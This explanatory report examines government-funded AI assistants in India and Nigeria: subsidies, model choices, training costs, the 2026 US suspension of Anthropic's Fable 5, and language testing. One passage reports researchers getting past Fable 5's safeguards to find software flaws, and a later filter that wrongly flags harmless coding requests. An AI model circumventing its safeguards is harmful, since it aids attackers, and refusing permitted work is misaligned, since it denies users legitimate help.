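# State-subsidised national AI assistants: alignment and oversight

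## What a national AI assistant is and which governments fund one

A national AI assistant is an AI system that answers citizens' questions or handles their dealings with the state, and that a government funds, part-owns, commissions or supplies with subsidised computing. India and Nigeria both have such programmes. Officials most often cite language as the reason for them. Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's communications minister, told African telecoms officials in July 2026 that modern AI systems meaningfully support fewer than two per cent of the continent's languages (Nnamani, 2026, *FG, partners unveil pan-African AI platform to promote indigenous languages*). Most of the rest are low-resource languages, which have little digital text or recorded speech for training, however many people speak them. Because many of the intended users read with difficulty, some of these assistants are voice-first,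 meaning people can use them by speaking and listening, without having to read.

The other reason is to have AI models, data and computing under domestic control, an aim usually called "sovereign AI". Governments get much more control over some parts of the system than others.

### A model, an app and a service bot

Announcements about these programmes tend to conflate language models, general chat apps and government-service bots. A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to continue a piece of text. It has no website or users of its own. A general chat app, such as ChatGPT, lets people type or speak to a model and ask about anything. A government-service bot answers a narrower set of questions, such as which form to use, what fee to pay and which office to contact.

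America.gov, which the US government launched in September 2026 with Google as its technology partner, is an example of a service bot. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits, forms, deadlines and eligibility (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*). It only gives information for now, but applications and renewals are expected from 2027.

A government can fund any one of these without the others. A good test result for a model is weak evidence about a bot that somebody else later builds on it.

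### How developers make an assistant

Building an assistant starts with pretraining, in which developers collect a huge amount of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train a model to predict each next token. This produces the base model. Most of an assistant's knowledge of the world comes from this stage, as does most of the cost. Meta pretrained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens and released it with open weights, so others can download, run and test the trained parameters.

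Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Nigeria's N-ATLAS is an example. Awarri Technologies, a Nigerian company, explains in the model's documentation, *N-ATLaS-LLM*, that it trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on example instructions and replies, about 318,000 in English and 200,000 each in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Awarri gives the total as over 400 million tokens in one place and 391,956,264 in another. Either way, Meta used nearly 40,000 times as much text to pretrain Llama 3. Awarri produced part of its data with Google Translate and OpenAI's GPT models, with people checking the translations, so N-ATLAS may also have picked up some of those systems' habits.

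Before each conversation, the operator gives the model standing instructions called the system prompt, which the user usually never sees. It is the easiest layer to change. The two-sentence system prompt in Awarri's sample code identifies the model as "a large language model trained by Awarri AI technologies". With that prompt, the model will tend to introduce itself as a Nigerian product, although it is derived from Meta's Llama. Indus, the Indian chat app described below, also has a system prompt. Operators can put much more in a system prompt than an introduction.

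A model's knowledge also goes out of date. Awarri's sample run from June 2025 shows a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, so the model could not have learned in training about a fee that changed between those dates. The standard remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a library of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from those. Separate programs called filters can block a question before it reaches the model or replace an answer before it reaches the user. A voice assistant also needs speech recognition to turn the user's question into text and text-to-speech to read the answer aloud.

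If a woman in Kano asks in Hausa what a passport renewal costs and hears the wrong figure, the speech recogniser may have transcribed her question incorrectly. The document library may hold last year's price list, or the model may have relied on its training data instead of the right document. She can't tell which fault occurred. Only someone with records from each layer can, and each fault needs a different repair.

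### India's programme

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (roughly US$1.2 billion) over five years, according to PIB, the government's press office.

The headline figure is best read as an upper limit, because the government has paid out much less so far. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports ₹19 crore spent in 2024–25, a 2025–26 budget that the government cut from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore, and a budget of ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27, which together come to under 18% of the outlay. IndiaAI had received only ₹400.94 crore, or 3.9% of the outlay, by 9 February 2026, according to veda.ng, a personal website that cites an answer to the upper house of parliament. Takshashila also counts over ₹1,100 crore of computing subsidy as already disbursed, which is hard to reconcile with the amount received unless it includes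 money the government had approved but not yet paid.

By August 2026 the Indian government had picked 20 proposals for home-grown models and approved 237 projects for subsidised computing, a minister told parliament (ANI, *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, 2026). The applicants keep the intellectual property. Several of the models, developed by Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani and Socket, came out in February at a summit in Delhi. Other developers can get them through AIKosh, a government library of AI tools (Tech Observer, *IndiaAI Mission launches four sovereign AI models for Indian languages*).

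Sarvam, founded in 2023 by Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar, is the best known of the four. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that the company trained its 30-billion and 105-billion-parameter models from scratch in India and released both under an open-source licence. It is developing a model with more than a trillion parameters. Sarvam's chat app is Indus, and its largest known government deployment is in the state of Maharashtra. Open Magazine's *Maharashtra Puts AI to Work* reports that the state approved it in August 2026 for about 2,500 officials, who will use it to draft notes, translate documents and search scanned records in 22 languages.

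Citizens are more likely to use Sarvam's technology through voice services. In February 2026 the government described a plan, in PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), to run the company's software inside the national identity authority's data centres. By August, according to Dhruvaraj, Sarvam's technology was powering voice services in 10 languages for Aadhaar, the national identity system. Sarvam says it handles more than two million conversations a day, a total that covers its whole business, including corporate customers, with no separate figure for Indus. Most Indians who use a chatbot use a foreign one. Dhruvaraj cites market data that give ChatGPT 330 million monthly users in India in May 2026 and Google's Gemini 229 million.

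BharatGen is a consortium of universities led by IIT Bombay and funded by the science ministry. DST's *Launch of BharatGen* promised models for text, speech and images "as a public good", with milestones up to July 2026. The project also draws on IndiaAI's computing subsidy. Its Param2 model has 17 billion parameters and is meant for developers to build on, and it does not come with an assistant for the public.

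Bhashini, the government's language platform, is easy to overlook because few people would recognise it as an assistant. It supplies translation, speech recognition and text-to-speech to other services. It has more than 350 models, serves over 500 government websites and covers 36 languages in text and 23 by voice. Its operator counts over 15 million inferences a day and more than six billion so far. An inference is one run of one model, and a spoken question that needs recognition, translation and a spoken reply can take several, so the number of daily users must be well below 15 million. The operator's count is still the strongest evidence of regular use that either country has produced.

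### Nigeria's programme

Nigeria's communications ministry, FMCIDE, launched N-ATLAS in September 2025 on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly. In FMCIDE's *Nigeria Launches Landmark AI Model Powered by Awarri*, Tijani called it "a national commitment to unity, inclusion, and global contribution". The release consists of a fine-tuned text model and four speech-recognition models, for Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian-accented English. Nigeria has over 500 languages, so the release covers only a small share of them.

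The ministry describes N-ATLAS as open source. Its licence lets anyone download and modify the model, but a project with more than 1,000 active users in a 30-day period needs a commercial agreement with Awarri and the ministry. A state government that used N-ATLAS to run a public helpline would exceed that limit almost immediately.

Evidence of use is limited and mixed. Awarri's chief executive, Silas Adekunle, said in July 2026 that the model had attracted about 5,000 developers, according to Nnamani. The model's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, showed 259 downloads in a month. The two figures could both be correct, since one download can serve a whole team and the 5,000 may include people who only looked at the model, but neither measures how many citizens have used it.

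Nigeria's national assistant is GovGuide Nigeria, launched in May 2026. It takes voice or text questions in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria unveils AI public services platform* lists its subjects as immigration procedures, document requirements, public programmes and specific agencies' services. FMCIDE called it "fully operational" at launch but gave no user numbers at or before that point. TechCabal's *Nigeria launches Meta-backed AI chatbot for government information access* (2026) reports that Meta built the bot with local partners, while the ministry and Meta's policy head credit the Nigerian firm Publica AI, working with Meta's open models. The ministry did not mention N-ATLAS, the model it had presented eight months earlier, in its launch statement.

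The ministry described access to GovGuide through the web, while Tech Economy reported that it is on WhatsApp, which has an estimated 51 million users in Nigeria. If GovGuide is available only on the web, TechCabal's concern about poor rural broadband and low smartphone use applies fully to the people it is meant to serve.

ATLAS Umoja, which Tijani announced in July 2026, is meant to turn N-ATLAS into a continental network. Its founding members are Nigeria, Kenya, Namibia and Togo, and its partners include Awarri and GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. So far it is an agreement to build models together.

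### What exists, and how much of it a government controls

The table puts these programmes beside three others that come up in the same discussions.

| Programme | What it is | Who backs it | Base model | Languages | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B and 105B (India) | Models | Private investors; IndiaAI Mission | Own, from scratch | Indian languages | Released to developers |
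| Indus (India) | Chat app | As above | Sarvam's own | 22 | Launched; Maharashtra has approved it for officials |
| BharatGen Param2 (India) | Model | Science ministry; IndiaAI Mission | Own | Indian languages | Released to developers |
| Bhashini (India) | Language platform | IT ministry | Over 350 models | 36 text, 23 voice | In daily public use |
| N-ATLAS (Nigeria) | Models | Communications ministry | Llama 3 8B for text | 4 | Released, with a 1,000-user cap |
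| GovGuide (Nigeria) | Service bot | Communications ministry; Meta | Meta's open models | 4 | Open to the public |
| ATLAS Umoja (Africa) | Network | Four governments; GSMA | None yet | African languages | Announced |
| SEA-LION (Singapore) | Models | State programme AI Singapore | Early versions own, later ones adapted | Southeast Asian languages | Released to developers |
| Sahabat-AI (Indonesia) | Models and chat service | Two companies, Indosat and GoTo | Adapted from Gemma and Llama | Indonesian and regional languages | Released |
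| Latam-GPT (Latin America) | Model | Chile's AI centre CENIA, with regional partners | Adapted from Llama | Mainly Spanish and Portuguese | For developers |

Very few of these projects are finished services for citizens. GovGuide is one, and Bhashini and the Aadhaar voice line reach the public through other agencies. The Maharashtra deployment is being approved and rolled out to staff. By the minister's count, government hackathons have produced 62 prototypes and 20 AI solutions that India's public institutions have deployed. Sarvam's trillion-parameter model, its planned data centres in Odisha and Tamil Nadu, and ATLAS Umoja have been promised but not yet delivered.

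The base-model column raises doubts about claims of sovereignty. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) defines sovereignty formally. It gives a country a score between 0 and 1 for its control of each of four things: data (D), computing (C), models (M) and norms (N), which means local languages, values and priorities. Sovereignty is the weighted sum of the four scores. Spending on any of them brings diminishing returns. Control over models rises with direct spending and also with the term θ × D × C, where θ measures how strongly data and computing reinforce each other. Because this term is a product, a country with excellent data and hardly any computing gets almost nothing from it. The weights represent political priorities, so two governments could score the same programme quite differently.

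Singh and Sengupta judged India to have footholds in data, computing and norms but to be weaker on models. Sarvam's releases a few months later made part of that judgement out of date, though the company trains on Nvidia chips. Their other criticism, which has held up better, was that India was building sovereign inputs without a coordinated way to manage updates, correct bias and monitor models after release. Nigeria's position is more uneven. N-ATLAS does well on norms because it exists for Nigerian languages, but it depends on an American company for nearly everything it learned before fine-tuning.

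### Five forms of subsidy

"Government-funded" covers several arrangements, which give the state different kinds of control over the result. The simplest is a grant. India's science ministry, for example, pays the BharatGen consortium and expects models that anyone can use.

India supports AI developers mainly through cheap computing. A public portal rents out 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run models, at under ₹100 an hour, compared with over ₹200 elsewhere, according to PIB's *India AI Stack* (2026). Sources disagree on what share of a model-builder's bill the state covers. PIB says up to 25% of computing costs, through a mix of grants and equity. The Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* says up to 40%. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports 100% for some work and 40% for other kinds. These figures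 may belong to different rounds of the scheme. For anyone overseeing such a programme, the signed agreement would be a more reliable source than any of them.

Governments can take equity in exchange for that computing. Sarvam issued the government debentures that should convert into 1–2% of the company, worth $15–30 million at a valuation of about $1.5 billion. That stake is too small to let the government steer the company through votes, but it gives the government an interest in the company's success, which creates a conflict if the government also has to regulate it.

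Guaranteed government business may matter more. Sarvam's revenue in the 2025–26 financial year was ₹45.1 crore, according to Dhruvaraj, and one big ministry contract could be more important to a firm of that size than a shareholder with 2%. Finally, a government can make the assistant free to citizens, as Nigeria does with GovGuide and as South Korea's scheme would do for its whole population. Free users have no subscription to cancel, so the operator loses one of the usual signs that a product is bad.

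A dispute in November 2026 showed how hard it is to tell what a subsidy has paid for. Sarvam had begun to offer its customers other developers' open-weight models, some of them Chinese, and critics asked whether public money was helping to sell foreign AI. According to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026), the government denied any misuse and said that its support was for developing Indian models and that the commercial service was separate. Sarvam added that the service runs on chips it bought with private investment. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, accept that a company with public support must answer for the capabilities it was supposed to develop, but they put more of the blame on a policy that picks a few firms and neglects the industry around them. There would have been less to dispute if the terms of support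 had specified which products they covered.

### The funder is also a subject of the answers

A government that funds a national assistant has a stake in many of its answers, because people often ask it about the state: whether they qualify for a pension, why an application failed, where to complain, or whether a minister's figure is right. A company that owns a commercial chatbot would also prefer that it not criticise the company, but people seldom ask a chatbot about its owner.

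A bot that retrieves only official documents is well equipped to quote a fee. But if someone asks whether a housing scheme reached the villages it was meant for, the bot will give the ministry's account, even if nobody has censored anything.

Governments can also hold several roles at once, such as regulating a company and working with it. According to TechCabal, Nigeria's data protection commission fined Meta $32.8 million over alleged violations that included unauthorised data transfers, and later reports indicated that it waived the fine after Meta agreed to cover legal costs and support privacy awareness work. A little over a year after the fine, Meta and the communications ministry launched GovGuide. TechCabal does not allege a connection, and there may be none. Still, Nigerians who want to know how to complain about Meta's handling of personal data may now ask a bot that Meta helped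 launch. Glory Chidera Madueke points out in allAfrica's *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (2026) that GovGuide arrived before the country had settled who oversees AI in the public sector.

Alignment normally means that an assistant does what it ought to do. For a national assistant, people disagree about whose wishes should determine what that is. The ministry, the citizen, the opposition and the company that built the model may each have a different answer.

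The conflict is more serious for a general chat app than for a service bot that only handles forms and fees. People don't expect a service bot to assess the government office it works for, just as they don't expect a passport leaflet to assess the passport office. A general chat app answers questions about elections, riots and budgets in a tone that doesn't suggest any particular source, and users may not know that the government helped pay for it.

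## Choosing whether to build, adapt or rent the model

A government can build, adapt or rent the language model behind a national assistant. Building means paying a developer to train a base model from scratch, as India has done with Sarvam and BharatGen. Adapting means fine-tuning an open-weight model, as Nigeria did with Llama. Renting means paying a foreign company for each question its model answers through an online interface (API).

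| | Build | Adapt | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High before launch, then the cost of serving users | Low for training; data and serving still cost money | Almost nothing before launch, then a fee for every question |
| Quality | Usually behind the best models, though possibly ahead in neglected languages | Close to that of the open model underneath | The best available overall |
| Control of values | Greatest, since the developer chooses the training data | Partial; the base model's habits remain | Mostly limited to the system prompt and filters |
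| Ability to audit | Full, if the developer keeps its training records and opens them | Testers can rerun a fixed version; the original training data is usually secret | Testers see only questions and answers, and the provider can change the model |
| Exposure to being cut off | Low for a finished model, higher for the next one | Low after the download | High; access can end the same day |

Developers often mix these options. Google announced that Sarvam and two other startups were fine-tuning its open model Gemma, according to an article on Magzter, although India had picked all three to train models from scratch. A startup can do both if it uses Gemma for one product and the subsidised model for another, but a funder needs to know which model each product uses. A ministry can also run a foreign open-weight model unchanged on computers in its own country. The developer then can't switch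 the model off, but the model keeps whatever values the developer trained into it.

### What a training run costs

Developers estimate the computing for a training run with a simple formula:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the token takes two, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹², or 1.2 × 10²³, operations.

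Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for this work, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Real training runs might get 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. At that rate, 1.2 × 10²³ operations would take one chip 300 million seconds, or about 83,000 hours, and 256 chips could finish in two weeks. If India's subsidised rate of under ₹100 an hour applied to H100s, the bill would be at most ₹8.3 million, less than US$100,000.

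That is much cheaper than most people would guess, but it leaves out most of what a government would pay for. Somebody has to collect and clean the text, and for low-resource languages that may mean paying people to write or record it. Engineers who can manage a training run are expensive. They will run many small experiments first, and some large runs will fail partway through. Serving users then takes about two operations per parameter for every token the model reads or writes, for as long as the assistant exists.

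The cheap model may not be worth having, either. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the same formula took six times as much computing as this example. A government that stopped at 2 trillion tokens would probably get a worse model than one it could have downloaded for free, except perhaps in languages that Meta neglected. Fine-tuning needs far less computing. One pass through N-ATLAS's training data would take about 13 H100-hours at the same chip speed, so when a government adapts a model, nearly all the money should go on data and people.

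### The Brazil and Mexico estimate

*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz et al., 2025) examines whether Brazil or Mexico could afford a much bigger training run, of 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That figure comes from DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are used for any one token. Only those 37 billion go into the formula. The goal was a model that was good enough for education, legal reasoning and administration and that a government could audit, not one that matched the best models.

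They compared the H100 with the older A100 over 90 and 150 days. They assumed prices of $33,000 per H100 and $12,000 per A100, 30% more for the rest of the machine, and an import duty of 16% in Brazil and none in Mexico. They also assumed that training would use 55.2% of each chip's peak speed, which they set at 2,000 trillion operations a second for the H100 and 312 trillion for the A100.

| Chips and schedule | Chips needed, by the study's formula | Published total cost |
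|---|---|---|
| H100, 90 days | about 350 | $13.9 million |
| H100, 150 days | about 210 | $8.4 million |
| A100, 90 days | about 2,240 | $32.6 million |
| A100, 150 days | about 1,340 | $19.7 million |

Nearly all of this cost is hardware, since electricity never exceeds $0.4 million. The H100 costs almost three times as much per chip as the A100 but is cheaper overall because it does over six times the work. A longer schedule saves money because fewer chips are needed. Every version costs less than the study's ceiling of $52 million, a figure taken from the first-year investment in a Mexican public internet programme. The grid could also supply enough power, although the 90-day A100 version would draw 1.49 megawatts, and anything above one megawatt tends to need extra permits and equipment.

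However, the published totals are too low. They match a 20% allowance for the rest of the machine instead of the 30% specified in the method, and they are almost the same for both countries despite Brazil's duty. With both errors corrected, the 90-day H100 version costs about $15 million in Mexico and $17 million in Brazil.

The assumed speed is a bigger problem. The study's 350 chips would finish in roughly 755,000 chip-hours, while DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million for V3, on a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At the more cautious speed in the example above, a 90-day run needs about 965 H100s and costs $41 million in Mexico or $48 million in Brazil. The study's conclusion that a middle-income country could afford the hardware still holds, but only just, and these costs exclude data, staff, failed runs and serving. The government would, however, own the chips afterwards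 and could use them to run the assistant.

DeepSeek-V3 dates from December 2024, and its weights are free to download. A government that repeated its training run now would spend tens of millions of dollars mainly to choose its own training data and to have staff who could train another model. Those benefits may be worth the price, but the funder should admit that it is mainly paying for them.

### The June 2026 suspension

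The best argument against renting is that the supplier's government can order it to suspend foreign access, as happened with two models made by Anthropic, an American AI company. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June a US government directive ordered it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the directive.

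The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, 2026).

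The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic tested weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and says they could find the same flaws, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down. Who was right hardly matters to a ministry in Delhi or Abuja, which would have had no warning, no part in the decision and nobody to appeal to. A better contract wouldn't have helped, since Anthropic objected to the order and still had to obey it that evening.

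When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had also added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. Few citizens ask a public service to debug software, so this change would hardly affect a national assistant, but the next one might. Anthropic and its own government had agreed on what the model would refuse, and the change applied to customers abroad too.

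Fable 5 had been public for only three days when it was shut down, so businesses can't have built much on it, although Kohli (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, writes that businesses around the world had built their workflows on a model that disappeared overnight. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, and a competently run service could have moved to one of them. Still, the US government showed that it can withdraw a commercial model worldwide within hours, and the power it used isn't limited to newly released models. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that, until Congress acts, American developers' flagship products can be suspended with little notice.

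### The argument in India

India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and the order set off an argument there within days. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, urged Indian organisations to try smaller domestic or open-source models, according to Outlook Business. Others wanted India to train models that could compete with the best. One proposal was for a fund of ₹500 billion a year (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*), about 24 times the IndiaAI Mission's average annual outlay. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, chairman of TCS, have argued that India would gain more from applying AI than from competing to build the largest models.

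Kumar, in *Govt To Double Down on Indigenous AI Infra Development*, reports that the government began work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure. Meanwhile, it was already testing critical software with other models that were "60-70% as capable as Mythos", S. Krishnan, the top official at the IT ministry, said in Gupta (2026), *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*. That figure concerns cybersecurity and doesn't measure how well the models would answer questions about pensions. Still, keeping a weaker model ready and finding out in advance how much weaker it is would be sensible for a national assistant too.

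Krishnan also said that American officials had assured India they would not cut off access to technology they had already provided (Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*). In the same conversation he recommended having at least three or four trusted suppliers of important technologies, which suggests he would not rely on an assurance alone.

### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics accept that renting is risky but doubt that a domestic model removes the risk. ThePrint's *India has built a sovereign AI model. Almost everything underneath is rented* (2026), an opinion piece by the network architect Kiran Gajendra, traces the suppliers behind Sarvam's models. Sarvam trained them on roughly 4,000 Nvidia chips, which are designed with American software, etched with Dutch machines and packaged by a Taiwanese company. Three companies, none of them Indian, make the memory. On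 this view, a country's independence is limited by the supplier it would find hardest to replace. Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) adds software frameworks and AI platforms to the list of dependencies.

All of this is true, but it groups together very different kinds of dependence. If the US stopped selling chips to India tomorrow, the chips already in Indian data centres would go on working for years, whereas a rented model would stop on the day it was ordered cut off. Cloud and software services can also be cut off quickly. Gajendra cites an American software provider that suspended service to a large Indian company in 2025 because of foreign sanctions, which froze the company's daily operations until a court intervened. A ministry that runs an Indian model on an American company's cloud therefore still faces much of the risk it paid to avoid.

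Gajendra makes a similar distinction between running AI and building it. He thinks running models domestically is easier than building them, and perhaps more important for a country's daily needs. That favours adapting an open-weight model over training a new one.

The sceptics' other point, about accuracy, is harder to answer. Small domestic models are cheaper to run and easier to control, but they often reason less well, as Shaastra, the magazine of IIT Madras, acknowledges. Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model looks competitive with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and scores 90.6 on the general-knowledge test MMLU (IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products*). But GPT-OSS-120B was never OpenAI's best model, and MMLU doesn't test knowledge of Indian public services such as ration cards.

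Suppose a foreign government cuts off a rented model for 19 days every year and the ministry has no substitute. About 5% of the year's questions would go unanswered. A domestic model that gives wrong answers five percentage points more often would fail about as many people. It would probably also do them more harm, because someone told the wrong fee may travel to an office with too little money instead of asking elsewhere. If the ministry has a working substitute, the outage does far less harm, and a domestic model has to be nearly as accurate as the rented one to be the better choice.

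Adapting an existing model is the sensible default for most governments. A ministry can download a good open-weight model, run it on domestic computers and test it regularly against the best rented ones. Building makes sense where open models handle the country's languages badly and fine-tuning doesn't fix it, or where the government wants the skills for their own sake and will pay for several generations of models. Renting is reasonable for a service bot that answers from official documents, if a second model is ready to take over.

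Adapting a model also carries a political risk, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of the firm AI&Beyond, told Gupta that models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen run much more cheaply on domestic infrastructure, but that the US might see their wide adoption as a geopolitical signal.

### What Sarvam's subsidy should have settled

Sarvam faced that problem in November 2026. On 17 November, its co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned that foreign models could turn India into a "digital colony" (Business Standard, *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026). The same week, Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that gives customers several models through one connection. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026), it offers Sarvam's own model alongside others from the Chinese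 companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, all running on computers in India.

Token Factory set off the dispute over whether public money was helping to sell foreign AI. The government and Sarvam answered that the subsidy and the commercial service were separate. Even if they were, part of the complaint may still hold, because a subsidy for one product frees a company's own money for another. The sums are large for Sarvam. If it paid ₹100 an hour less than the market rate for 4,000 chips, the discount was worth about ₹29 crore a month, and two months of that would exceed its revenue for all of 2025–26. But Token Factory arguably also supports Indian independence. A customer who uses DeepSeek's model through it sends no data to China, and nobody in Beijing or Washington can switch off the copy. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argue that India should judge its policy by the depth of the industry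 that results, including companies that host models, and by that measure Token Factory might count as a success.

The state's 1–2% stake in Sarvam does not settle any of this. The public should gain if Sarvam's value rises, but that could happen because Token Factory sells a lot of access to DeepSeek, which might not satisfy a government that wanted an Indian model.

A subsidy agreement can deal with most of these problems in advance. It should name the models the money is for and require the company to log its use of subsidised chips, so that an auditor can check that the chips were used only for those models. It should also state whether the company may sell competing foreign models, and what happens to the weights and the public service if the company fails or a foreign buyer takes it over. Gajendra would add a firm date when support ends, because Indian industries that the state protected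 for decades after independence stopped improving. An end date is risky if citizens depend on the assistant by then, so the agreement should separate support for the company from payment for the service.

### Sovereignty as a product

Companies that sell chips and cloud services have good reason to encourage governments to build. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) argues that these companies have turned sovereignty into a product and now largely decide what the word means. The paper draws on Nvidia's blog posts on the subject from 2019 to 2025 and on material from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that "every country needs sovereign AI", and the company is working with more than ten governments on it. In India, Nvidia has trained over 100,000 developers, and startups use its Hindi model. A country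 that follows this advice may end up with domestic data centres but depend on one American supplier for its chips, models and training courses.

Cloud companies use "sovereignty" mostly to mean where data is stored. Amazon and Microsoft sell "sovereign" clouds that keep European customers' data in Europe, but a ministry that buys one still depends on a company that can cut off its service and that American law can require to hand over its data.

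Yew and colleagues compare this with oil. Aramco, while still American-owned, described its business in Saudi Arabia as a partnership in building the nation. When producing countries won better contracts in the 1970s, many still couldn't exercise much authority because they lacked people able to scrutinise the companies. The comparison is imperfect, as they admit, since oil companies came to buy a resource and AI companies come to sell one. They also rely heavily on marketing, which is weak evidence of what any particular contract gives a government. And Nvidia's chips may be the right purchase even though Nvidia has a commercial interest in recommending them. But the point about scrutiny applies well to AI. A government can own a model's weights outright and have nobody on its staff who could retrain it, or even tell whether the supplier had done so properly.

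### Before signing

A funder should have written answers to these questions before committing money:

- What will citizens use on the day after the supplier stops? The answer should name a second model that the operator has already tested in every language the assistant offers. Companies that switch models face new testing, retraining and certification, as Gupta notes, and it is better to do that work before an emergency.
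- Has anyone tried all three options on the same questions? A few hundred real questions from citizens, put to a rented model, an open-weight one and a domestic one, cost very little compared with a training run.
- Who pays for the next model? A budget that covers only one training run is a plan to have an old model.
- Who holds the weights and the training records, and can the government move them to another company's computers without permission?
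- Does the licence allow for the expected number of users?
- Where do citizens' questions go, and how long does the supplier keep them? Anthropic required 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5.
- Which product does the subsidy pay for, and when does it stop?

The signs of a wrong choice differ between the options. A government that should not have built its own model will find its departments quietly using ChatGPT, or will see free open-weight models overtake the national one in the country's main languages while the developer asks for more money to catch up. The usual problem with an adapted model is that it still runs on a base model from years earlier, because the people who fine-tuned it have left and nobody kept the data in a usable form. A ministry that has rented unwisely may notice that answers change although its own staff changed nothing, or may start limiting how many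 questions people can ask because each one adds to the bill. If its staff can't say how long a move to another supplier would take, they have probably never tried one.

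## Testing the assistant in the languages citizens speak

A government can't choose sensibly between building, adapting and renting a model until someone has tested the candidates in the languages its citizens speak, because English scores are a poor guide to performance in other languages. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compares models on AfroBench-Lite, a standard test of seven tasks such as reading comprehension, mathematics and translation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 across 14 African languages. Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B averaged 79.5 in English but only 52.6 in the African languages. A ministry that looked only at the English scores would see a gap of 1.5 points between the two models and miss the gap of 14.4 points in the African languages.

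### Why models do worse in some languages

The main cause is a shortage of text. FineWeb, a large public collection of web text for pretraining, holds over 14 trillion English words. Its multilingual companion, FineWeb2, holds about 11 billion in Hindi, less than a thousandth as many (NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, 2026, *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*). Azime and colleagues found that all African languages together make up less than 0.5% of FineWeb2's documents. *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers 12 Indian languages with over 1.2 billion native speakers, attributes the shortage partly to patchy web and Wikipedia coverage, spelling variation, and scattered digital resources.

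Much of the available text is also machine-translated. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, an Indian research lab, have released 2.8 trillion tokens in India's 22 officially recognised languages, all machine-translated from English documents. Adding this text to natural text improved the models they trained. But Tamil text translated from English web pages is unlikely to contain much about ration shops in Tamil Nadu, and it may contain translation errors.

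The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, makes the problem worse. Developers usually build one by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the most common pair in a sample of text until the vocabulary is full (128,256 entries for Llama 3). When the sample is mostly English, common English words each get their own entry, while a Hausa word such as *gwagwarmaya* ("struggle") may take four or five tokens.

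Suppose English takes 1.3 tokens per word and a local language takes 3.0. Both figures are assumptions, since the real ones vary with the language and the tokeniser. Awarri Technologies recommends keeping N-ATLAS to 8,092 tokens, which have to hold the system prompt, any retrieved documents, the conversation and the reply:

- English: 8,092 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 6,200 words
- Local language: 8,092 ÷ 3.0 ≈ 2,700 words

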